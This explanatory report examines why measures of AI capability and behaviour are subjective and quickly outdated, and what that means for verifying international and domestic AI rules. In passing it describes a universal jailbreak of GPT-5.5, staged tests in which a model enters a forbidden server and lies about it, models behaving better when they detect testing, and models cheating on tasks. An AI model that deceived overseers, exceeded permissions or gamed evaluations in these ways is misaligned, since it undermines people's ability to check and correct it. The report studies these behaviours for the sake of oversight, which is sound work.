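# Why measures of AI capabilities and behaviour are subjective and go out of date quickly, and what this does to verification

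## What does a verifier need from a measure?

Verification of AI rules means checking whether a state or a company is keeping its commitments on artificial intelligence. The rules may be part of a treaty, a domestic statute or a company's own published policy. Many of them depend on what an AI system can do or how it behaves, so somebody has to measure that. The available measures rest partly on human judgement and go out of date within months or a few years, while treaties and statutes usually have to last much longer.

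Verification is any process by which one party checks whether another is keeping to an agreed rule. For example, two rival states might agree not to train any AI model above a stated level of hacking ability. When a laboratory in one state finishes a new model, its government has to show the other that the model is below the limit. The state that has to show compliance is the prover, and the state that checks is the verifier. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, uses the two words this way and adds that a state may have to be both at once, proving its own compliance while it checks its rival's.

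Hacking ability is a capability, meaning something an AI system can do when someone sets it up and prompts it to do its best. Behaviour is what the system tends to do in given circumstances. A model might be able to break into a bank's network and still refuse every request to do so. That model would violate a limit on capability but might comply with a rule about behaviour. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists both, as "capabilities and propensities", among the things verification could cover.

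Suppose the negotiators settle on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It consists of one hundred simulated company networks, and a model gets a point for each network from which it steals a marked file. The negotiators then need a threshold, the value at which a duty, limit or prohibition begins to apply, and they choose forty points (both numbers are invented). Instead of testing skill, they might limit a proxy, a quantity that is easier to observe and stands in for the one that matters. The usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

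Most proposals so far rely on proxies. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them set thresholds, all in computing power, but they disagree on how much is dangerous. Their outright bans on training start at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold range. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful models of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP. The strictest ban would therefore have covered models that already existed, while the loosest would have allowed a hundredfold increase in computing power.

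The hacking agreement is hypothetical. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that neither comes with any means of verification. The closest idea in the literature is in Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which considers restricting systems that can carry out cyber attacks on their own "at a certain level of capability". Finke thinks such a limit is possible in principle and would be more accurate than a cap on compute, but for now prefers restrictions that are easier to verify, partly because nobody has a specification of capability levels that would stand up to an adversary.

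### Why verification decides which agreements are possible

States often refuse to bind themselves unless their rivals are bound too, and a promise does little to bind a rival if nobody can check it. Harack and colleagues explain this with the prisoner's dilemma. Both states would rather hold back together than race together, yet each does best if it races while the other holds back, so in a single round both race. If the game repeats, restraint can pay off, because a state that cheats now loses the other's cooperation later. But that only works when each state can find out what the other did. Future punishment carries more weight when the parties interact often and violations come to light quickly. Wasil and colleagues similarly say that warning signs should be "early and reliable", where early means before the violator has gained any meaningful advantage.

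States did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until negotiators had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, and the great powers accepted this partly because they doubted that a secret violation would seriously threaten them. On this reasoning, an AI agreement with high military stakes is closer to the chemical case. But two treaties are a small sample, and Harack and colleagues say the biological convention also lacks a protocol because effective inspection would have meant gathering information on civilian biotechnology firms, possibly including their trade secrets.

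They also distinguish between being verifiable in theory and in practice. A rule is verifiable in theory if keeping or breaking it leaves evidence that the verifier could in principle obtain. Rules about where certain physical objects are meet this standard, unlike pledges about a state's intentions. A rule is verifiable in practice if existing tools can get that evidence to the verifier with a level of expense, delay and lost secrecy that both sides will accept. This can change with effort: Harack and colleagues judge rules on computation in data centres unverifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious work.

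A limit on hacking ability seems verifiable in theory, since a model either gets into a network or does not. But a verifier can check the limit only if the states agree on what "a stated level" means. Otherwise no observation could show that a state had broken the rule, and the pledge would be little better than a declaration of good intentions. Harack and colleagues work out in detail how a verifier could test a secret model without learning its secrets, but they mostly leave this problem to others and expressly decline to detail what a rule about model behaviour should contain. Two states could therefore follow their advice exactly and still be running a bad test, even if they ran it very securely.

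### Five requirements

Finke asks what conditions should allow states to relax a limit on AI. A good condition should be accurate, meaning it captures the true level of risk, and verifiable, meaning nobody can dispute whether the parties have met it. Conditions that do better on one of these generally do worse on the other. A fixed expiry date scores high on verifiability because anyone can check it, but low on accuracy because it has no connection with whether AI has become safer. Progress in safety research scores high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability.

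A measure must meet five conditions before a verifier can use it to judge compliance with a rule. It needs an agreed definition, and it must give the same result when different people apply it. It must be hard to manipulate for a party that wants a particular result. It must also give a clear answer in cases near the rule's limit, and keep its meaning for as long as the rule applies.

Diplomats often leave key terms undefined. In November 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). An inspector would have to know which decisions are major, and whether an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved. "Hacking ability" could likewise mean finding flaws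 in software, writing code that exploits them, or running a whole intrusion without help. A model may be good at one of these and poor at another.

Different testers should also get the same result, or at least results that differ by less than the distance between the measured value and the limit. Finke describes a 2025 experiment by Zou and colleagues in which testers got very different results. Testers with good incentives had a fixed amount of time to make an AI system produce harmful output, and in about 3,000 hours of combined effort none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. The researchers then opened the challenge to the public, and within five days several people had found strategies that worked on all ten. A verifier who saw only the first trial would have thought the system much safer than it was.

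Some of the people involved will want a particular answer. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard at satisfying the letter of a condition, whatever its purpose, and others to work just as hard at keeping restrictions in place after the danger has passed. Companies can work around even hardware rules. Harack and colleagues recall that after the United States limited what Nvidia could sell to China, the company designed new chips for the Chinese market. The obvious way to game a benchmark is to train for the test, so they advise states to keep some of their test content secret. But this gives the prover a new worry, because it must then run a rival's hidden questions on its own model. The verifier could, for instance, include images of a camouflage pattern to learn whether the prover's military AI can recognise it.

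A verifier also needs a measure precise enough to distinguish cases just below a limit from cases just above it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was hard to verify partly because it covered only one of two very similar missiles. In the hacking case, suppose the new model scores 38 against a limit of 40. If the hundred networks are a fair sample of the ones the states care about, and success on one is independent of success on another, the standard error of that score is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 100), or nearly 5 points. The model's true success rate could plausibly be between about 28 and 48 per cent. Estimating it to within two points would take roughly 2,300 networks.

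Harack and colleagues remark that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable. How much doubt to tolerate is a political choice. One remedy they suggest is to combine imperfect checks. If a cheat has a 20 per cent chance of evading one check and a 5 per cent chance of evading another, the chance of evading both is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 per cent, provided the checks fail independently. Two benchmarks based on the same mistaken idea of hacking would tend to fail together.

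A verifier also needs a measure to keep its meaning for as long as the agreement lasts, which can be more than a decade. Finke notes that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had a minimum duration of around 14 years and that the START treaty on nuclear arms had a term of 15. The naval treaty limited the displacement of warships and the diameter of gun barrels, and the units for these meant the same thing throughout. Stable units did not save the treaty, since several parties violated it, in spirit or outright, and Japan eventually gave notice that it would withdraw. Finke's own proposal for AI has a first term of five years, which is short for a treaty but still a very long time for an AI benchmark to keep its meaning.

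### Counting chips and rating skill

Counting the AI chips in a data centre is easier in almost every respect than rating a model's skill at hacking. The parties can define a chip by its make and specification, two inspectors in the same room should reach the same total, and there is no dispute about which of two totals is larger. A prover can hide chips in another building, but it cannot make the ones in front of the inspector look like fewer. The UN Scientific Advisory Board recommends computing power as a target for verification because it is physical, detectable and quantifiable. Many properties of advanced models, by contrast, are hard to verify directly, even for the companies that built them.

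The chip count stays exact but becomes less relevant to hacking over time. Finke points out that a cap on training compute would not stop AI from improving, because better data and algorithms would keep making models more capable at the same level of compute. The skill rating measures what the two states fear, but it does poorly on nearly everything else on the list, not least because a low score does not prove that an ability is absent.

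### What "subjective" and "out of date" mean

Calling a capability measure subjective can mean three things, each with a different remedy. First, the parties may disagree about the concept. One state may think hacking ability includes tricking employees into giving up their passwords, while another thinks it covers only attacks on software. More careful scoring won't settle this, so they have to negotiate. Second, the parties may agree on the concept, but the result depends on conventions the tester chose. For example, one laboratory gives the model an hour per network and reports 25 points, while another gives it a week and reports 45. Neither is wrong, and either could repeat its own result. They need a written protocol, though someone still has to justify the time limit it sets. Third, the score may depend on the opinion of a judge, the person or AI model that decides whether an answer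 or action counts as a success. Deciding whether a model stole a file takes little judgement, but assessing a written plan of attack that it never carried out takes a lot, so it is sensible to use several judges for such plans and report how often they disagree.

The verifier and the prover also have to negotiate who does the judging. Harack and colleagues observe that a verifier will trust a human assessor somewhat more than a purely automated test, but the prover has good reason to fear that a human will remember what they have seen.

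A measure can go out of date in two ways. The first is that the test no longer distinguishes between models, as when every new model scores 98 or 99 out of 100. The second is that a threshold no longer matches the level at which models become dangerous. Suppose a score of 40 was alarming when the states signed their agreement. Three years later, defenders may have repaired the flaws that made that score alarming, or criminals may have learned to combine several weaker models, so that the danger now begins at 30.

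These failures can occur separately. A benchmark on which all the best models score 98 is useless for ranking them, but it may still serve a rule with a limit of 40, since a model at 98 is clearly over it. A test may also still separate models well after the limit written into the treaty no longer serves its purpose. Replacing the test would fix a failure to rank models, but it wouldn't correct the treaty's limit.

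### The same problem within one country

This also applies when the parties are not states. A regulator that must decide whether a company's model is too dangerous to release is a verifier, and the company is a prover with a commercial interest in the answer. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes evaluation, which measures what a model does, from verification, which checks whether claims about the model are true, and finds that legal instruments often treat the two together. The study counts a provision as evaluation or verification only if it directs an identified actor to measure or check a specified thing, so a duty to audit every year does not count if it leaves out what the audit must examine.

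Domestic regulators have advantages over a foreign inspector. They can go to court for documents, and under some laws they can fine a company or keep its product off the market. But a court order for a company's test results does not settle what the tests should have measured. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that rules in the European Union, the United States and China rely on audits and on developers' own reports, and warns that self-reporting is no substitute for outside checks. In the United States, outside checks appear limited. In an opinion piece of October 2026, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin interpret the voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House as leaving most safety testing to the laboratories, and say the government's role in validating the results is still unclear. They put the annual budget of the main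 federal testing centre at 15 million dollars, compared with nearly 90 million for its British counterpart.

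## How are AI capabilities and behaviour measured?

Simulated networks are only one way to measure a model's hacking ability. A tester could also give the model an exam on computer security, ask professionals to compare its advice with a rival's, or look at what customers do with it. These methods produce different kinds of results and differ in who or what judges success. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) sorts scoring into three types, depending on whether a program, people or another AI model judges the answer. Two hostile parties will usually find a program's score easiest to accept, because each can run the program and get the same result, but this only works for tasks where a program can check success.

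### Questions and tasks that a program can score

In a question benchmark, the tester gives the model a fixed list of questions, and a program compares the answers with a key to calculate the percentage correct. El Filali and Bedar describe two ways of doing this. With multiple-choice questions, the tester can check which letter the model assigns the highest probability, without having it write an answer. This takes little computation and is easy to repeat, but it can favour models that have had more exposure to the format. The other way is to have the model write out an answer, which is closer to real use but requires the program to recognise correct answers in many different wordings.

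FrontierMath is a question benchmark made up of very hard mathematics problems. The research institute Epoch AI runs it on many companies' models with the same standard set-up. On its hardest tier, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

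An agent task comes closer to measuring what the negotiators of a limit on hacking would want to know. The tester gives the model a computer, some tools and a goal, and a program checks the result at the end. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated attack on a corporate network with 32 steps, which it estimates would take an expert 20 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 can complete it. The result is again usually a percentage of successes, but testers sometimes add the time or money the model needed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7 per cent and took roughly 75 minutes per task.

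Automatic scoring only helps if someone has specified the task properly. El Filali and Bedar give the example of instructions that leave out a file path the scoring program expects. A model that fails such a task may have done the work and saved it in the wrong place. The result also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions.

### METR's time horizon

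METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, converts AI agents' results on tasks into a length of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take a person between one second and 30 hours. The researchers paid skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times as each task's length. Each model attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts. Where the scores were continuous, the researchers set a cut-off near human performance so that every run counted as a success or a failure.

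They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fit finds the values of h and β that best match the model's record. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50 per cent time horizon. β is how steeply the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

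The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. For 80 per cent, the expression inside σ must equal ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80 per cent horizon is h × 2^(−1.39/β). Kwa and colleagues found that it was four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. The difference was much larger for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR measured on its original task suite in December 2025. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, a forum post that reproduces METR's announcement, gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. These figures imply a β of about 0.4, so each doubling of task length cut the model's odds of success by only about a third.

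If a treaty banned models with a time horizon above one hour, Opus 4.5 would break the rule at a 50 per cent success rate but comply at 80 per cent. The choice of success rate also changes which model is ahead. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a slightly longer 80 per cent horizon than Opus 4.5, at 32 minutes, but a shorter 50 per cent horizon. A cautious regulator might prefer a 95 per cent success rate, where the fitted curve for Opus 4.5 gives a horizon of about two minutes, but Kwa and colleagues did not have enough tasks to measure such high success rates with confidence. Even at 50 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR doubted the upper end, which it attributed to having too few long tasks.

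People who have not read the method can easily misread a 50 per cent horizon. It does not measure how long a model can work without supervision, or mean that the model has an even chance of success on each task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs were independent. A verifier therefore learns less from repeating a task than from adding a new one.

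The horizon also depends on whose working times are used to measure task length. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a codebase's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. The models' results fitted the contractors' times. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire two hours. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29 per cent of the times in the current suite of 228 tasks are expert estimates, used because METR had no valid timed attempts.

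Nguyen and Fithian also question METR's formula, which assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They estimated the relationship from the data instead, and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their version predicts success on unseen tasks better than METR's does, and for some models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes it moves the estimate outside METR's confidence interval. They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their finding means that a rule triggering an inspection whenever a company's horizon grew tenfold would require very different amounts of progress at different points on the scale.

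### Composite indices

Because a single benchmark covers a narrow range of skills, several organisations combine many benchmarks into one score. The simplest way is to average them, as the testing company Artificial Analysis does in its Intelligence Index. Version 4.0 of the index gave equal weight to agent tasks, programming, scientific reasoning and a general category. It also replaced three older tests with harder ones, and the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*, although no model had become worse.

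The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) infers an ability from the whole pattern of scores, much as some school examinations do. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind it:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 per cent. A benchmark has a steep slope if its questions are about equally hard, because a small increase in capability then takes a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them.

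C, D and α cannot be observed directly, so Ho and colleagues estimated them using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They chose the values that brought the predicted scores closest to the actual ones, with a small penalty on extreme values. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on.

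The zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary, because the predictions stay the same if one adds the same number to every C and D, or halves every C and D and doubles every α. The researchers therefore chose an easy benchmark, WinoGrande, and set its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of 83 and 93 per cent on WinoGrande. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, it would predict 12 and 90 per cent. The published index rescales capabilities to more convenient numbers. According to Epoch AI's own summary of the trend, OpenAI's o3 scores 147, and the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

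Such an index can stay useful after the benchmarks in it go out of date, which makes it attractive for a long agreement. It also agrees fairly well with METR's results. In a comparison by Ho and colleagues, capability scores accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. But a treaty that set a limit of "160 on the Epoch index" would also have to fix the list of benchmarks and the anchor. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, even if every model's answers stayed the same.

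They also acknowledge that one number cannot fully describe a model. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. This matters for the hacking agreement because a model could be average overall and exceptional at breaking into networks. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, adds that an average score and an inferred ability are different concepts, and that people who confuse them can misread the results.

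New models are also hard to measure because few people have tested them. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services using similar mathematics, pulls its least certain estimates towards the typical capability of models released at about the same time. This is sensible for studying prices, but in a compliance case it would mean judging a company's model partly by its competitors' models.

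According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic adapted the ECI for internal use with hundreds of mostly private benchmarks, and the scores from this version are not directly comparable with the public ones.

### Preference votes and reversed rankings

Users of the website Arena compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Arena turns their votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. Only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. On the usual Elo scale, a model that is d points ahead of another should win a share of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the votes between them. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the overall list in the week of 12 to 18 October 2026 with 1525 points, and Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 1507, according to IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). With that 18-point lead, Argon should win about 53 per cent of the votes between the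 two.

Arena calculates its scores objectively, but from votes that are matters of opinion. El Filali and Bedar warn that voters may reward long or confident answers over accurate ones. Most voters could not tell whether a plan for hacking a bank would work, so the method is little use to a verifier trying to enforce a limit on hacking.

Measures of general capability often disagree about which model is best. In July 2026 the Artificial Analysis index ranked Claude Opus 5 first with 61 points, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that the Epoch index ranked the same three models in the opposite order, with Sol ahead of Fable 5 at 161 and Opus 5 at 159. A law that put extra duties on the most capable model would have applied to Anthropic under the first index and to OpenAI under the second. Some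 of this disagreement is probably noise, since Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals for several earlier models are about three to five points wide, which makes a two-point gap weak evidence.

The reversals are larger for GPT-6 Astra. In September 2026 Epoch AI gave it 167, the highest score on its index at the time. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions from many academic fields, Astra scored 57.2 per cent with tools and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0, according to OpenAI's own table of results, which noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces. The order was reversed on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where Astra scored 97.6 per cent and Fable 5.1 scored 87.8, according to figures that the software vendor Vellum copied from the same table. Either company could truthfully claim to have the better model by choosing which benchmark to cite.

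Even on a single index, the ranking of models can change between versions. OpenAI's table used version 4.1.1 of the Artificial Analysis index, on which Astra scored 61.2 and came fourth. By 9 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) was reporting 53 points for Astra and a tie with Fable 5.1 for first place. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* later showed a score of 57. In November 2026 a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, led the index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A limit of 60 points would have to name the index version to be meaningful.

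Ranking models by votes produces yet another order. On Arena's programming list in October, Astra was ninth, eight points behind Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. The margins of error overlap, so the two may be equally popular. On a separate list for building web pages, Astra came second.

### Experts and trials with people

In red-teaming, experts attack a system to find out what it can do or whether its safeguards hold. They can follow up promising leads, which a fixed test cannot do. AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a general method of getting past the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer reports that AISI could not test the final configuration properly.

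Red-teaming usually produces a finding, with the attack itself as evidence. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and the other party can repeat it. A failed attempt proves much less, as the experiment by Zou and colleagues showed. The number of hours until the first success could be used as a score, but it would measure the attackers as well as the model.

A trial measures how much AI helps people. Researchers randomly assign people or tasks to one of two groups, with or without AI, and compare the results. They report the difference with a margin of error, for example as the percentage of time saved or the number of additional people who finished. A 2025 trial tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory work in biology. The question behind many rules on dangerous capabilities is whether somebody could do more harm with the model than without it, and a trial comes closer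 to answering it than any other measure.

Trials are slow, however, and working habits can change while they run. METR is redesigning its experiment on how AI affects the speed of software developers, partly because many developers now have AI agents working on several tasks at once. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), this makes the time a person spends on each task harder to define.

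### Measures of behaviour

Testers often measure behaviour by staging a scenario. They might ask a model to repair one server in a simulated company, leave the password for a second server in plain view, and forbid the model to log in to it. They then run the scenario, say, a hundred times and report the share of runs in which the model entered the second server. A program can detect whether the model did so, but a person or another AI model usually judges from the transcript whether it lied about it afterwards.

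NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, on how hard it is to draw conclusions beyond a test's specific setting. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Mallen still considers some findings meaningful, and thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current systems cheat on a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal.

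Researchers can also inspect a model's internal activity. A language model passes long lists of numbers through many layers of calculation. Researchers record these numbers while the model gives answers they have already labelled, for example as honest or deceptive, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two groups apart. The probe gives a probability for each new answer, for example that it is deceptive. The accuracy of the labels limits the accuracy of the probe, and using it requires access to the model's internals, which a prover would be reluctant to give a rival state.

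Reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers requires less access, but a model may also reason without writing anything. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures how far models get without written reasoning on 43 benchmarks. GPT-5.5 had a 50 per cent horizon of roughly three minutes, and the figure has doubled about every year since 2019. These horizons are not comparable with METR's, because the tasks and conditions are different. If the result holds more widely, models still have to write down much of their reasoning on long tasks, and a monitor can read it.

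Finally, a company can monitor a model in use. Its software flags suspicious requests or actions, staff review some of them, and the company may ban the accounts responsible. This produces counts of incidents under real conditions, where users behave in ways no tester thought of. But the evidence only arrives once people are using the model, and the company usually controls the data. A fall in incidents could also mean either that the model behaves better or that the company is looking less carefully.

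### The measures against the five requirements

None of these measures meets all five requirements of a verifier. For a limit on hacking ability, agent tasks with automatic checks are probably the best starting point. Red-teaming could serve as a second check, because experts can find abilities that a fixed list of tasks misses. The ratings below are rough judgements that assume the prover wants to appear compliant.

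| Kind of measure | Agreed definition | Same result from different testers | Hard to manipulate | Clear near the limit | Keeps its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question benchmark | Good, but narrow | Good with one set-up | Poor if questions leak | Good with many questions | Poor |
| Agent tasks with automatic checks | Good if well specified | Fair; depends on harness | Fair if tasks stay secret | Fair; often few tasks | Poor |
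| Time horizon | Fair; must state the success rate | Fair; depends on human times | Fair if tasks stay secret | Poor; wide intervals | Fair if longer tasks exist |
| Composite index | Poor; arbitrary scale | Good with the same data | Fair; many tests to game | Fair; gaps often within error | Fair if versions are linked |
| Preference votes | Poor | Fair with many votes | Poor; style wins votes | Poor | Poor; ratings are relative |
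| Expert red-teaming | Fair | Poor; depends on the experts | Fair; prover may restrict access | Poor; seldom gives a score | Fair; experts can adapt |
| Trials with people | Good | Fair; depends on participants | Fair | Poor unless large | Poor; slow to repeat |
| Staged scenarios | Poor | Fair; depends on the judge | Poor if the model spots the test | Fair with many runs | Poor |
| Inspection of internal activity | Poor | Fair with the same labels | Uncertain | Poor | Poor; needs refitting for new models |
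| Monitoring in use | Fair | Poor; company controls the data | Poor | Fair for counts | Fair |

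## Where does judgement enter a capability score?

Even when a program scores a test and nobody has to judge individual answers, people have already decided what the test is about, which tasks it contains, whom to compare the model with, how to run it and what the program should count. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra achieved 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in 2026. The score involved all of these decisions, although a program calculated it from the model's moves.

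### From a concept to a set of games

The benchmark described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) is meant to measure "agentic intelligence", which the paper divides into four abilities: exploring an unfamiliar environment, working out how it behaves, deciding what to aim for, and planning how to get there. Each game in the benchmark is a grid of coloured cells that changes when the player makes a move, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar objects because they wanted to test reasoning instead of knowledge. Someone who thinks intelligence is mostly the skilled use of knowledge would build a different test.

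Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers study things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading research conferences. About 22 per cent of the articles describing them did not define what the benchmark measured. Where articles did give definitions, 48 per cent of these were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 27 per cent relied at least partly on tasks that were easy to obtain. Questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, for example, use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers. Only 16 per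 cent of the articles used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53 per cent offered evidence of their benchmark's construct validity.

The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so these shares may not hold for the tests that AI companies and government institutes use today. Some concepts have no agreed definition, so a paper that uses a contested one is not necessarily flawed. Contested definitions are a bigger problem in a treaty, because each party can pick the definition under which it complies.

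*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviews about 100 studies of problems with benchmarks. It sorts the problems into nine groups, one of which includes weak construct validity, where a test does not measure what it is meant to measure. The reviewers looked for critical papers, so the review cannot show how common the flaws are, but it has good examples of them. One AI model seemed very accurate at spotting collapsed lungs in X-ray images, but it was detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors use to treat the condition, which appeared in most of the positive images. When researchers removed the images with drains, performance fell by more than 20 per cent. Better scoring would not have revealed the problem, because the model's right answers had been counted accurately.

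Even when everyone agrees on the concept, the tasks are only a sample of those that could represent it. *Schema* (2026), a paper on a system that plays the ARC-AGI-3 games, lists 25 public games, 55 that the organisers keep for their own tests, and 55 for a competition. The designers considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs. A different percentage would have produced a different collection. The negotiators of the hacking agreement would face similar choices about their hundred networks, such as whether to include networks with security staff on watch.

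### Which people set the comparison

ARC-AGI-3 scores a model by comparing it with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. *VISTA* (2026), another paper on playing the games, gives the formula for each level of a game:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Here a is the number of moves the model made, and h is the median number among first-time players who finished the level. A model that needs twice as many moves as the median player gets 25 per cent, because the formula squares the ratio. A level that the model does not finish scores zero. Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, a model that finishes only the first three at the human pace gets (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29 per cent, although it has finished half the levels.

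ARC Prize has already changed this formula once. Originally h was the second-best player's number of moves. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one unusually efficient, perhaps lucky, run could then set the standard for a whole level. ARC Prize switched to the median on 14 April 2026, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). On the same day the cap on a level's score rose from 1.0 to 1.15, which lets strong play on one level make up for weaker play on another. Suppose the second-best player finished a level in 12 moves, the median player took 20, and a model took 24. The model would score 25 per cent under the old rule and 69 per cent under the new one.

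What counts as human level is also unclear. People can solve all of the games, and a score of 100 per cent corresponds roughly to the median player who finished each level, but many players did not finish. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent. Astra's 62.7 per cent is therefore well below the first standard but above the second. OpenAI has an interest in the lower standard, but its estimate is plausible because anyone who gives up halfway through a game loses most of the points.

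The designers could also have measured efficiency in time, computing power or money, and they admit in their paper that counting only moves is an "opinionated" decision. Thinking between moves does not count against the score, which suits a model that can reason at length before each one. ARC Prize analysed a run with a set-up that used OpenAI's own features and found that Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. A score based on cost would instead have rated people as more efficient, because they were far cheaper. They received about 13 dollars for each game they attempted, plus 5 dollars for each one they completed. Astra's best run cost 18,817 dollars, or about 340 dollars per game if it played each of the 55 games once.

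### How hard the tester tries

Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. For example, a tester can choose how much the model reasons before it acts. ARC Prize tried six reasoning settings with its Standard harness, and Astra's score ranged from 17.5 per cent at "low" to 62.7 per cent at "max". It scored 35.2 per cent at "none", twice its score at "low", so a tester cannot assume that each step up will improve the result. The run at "max" was also the cheapest of the six, at about 26,000 dollars, compared with nearly 50,000 for the run at "none".

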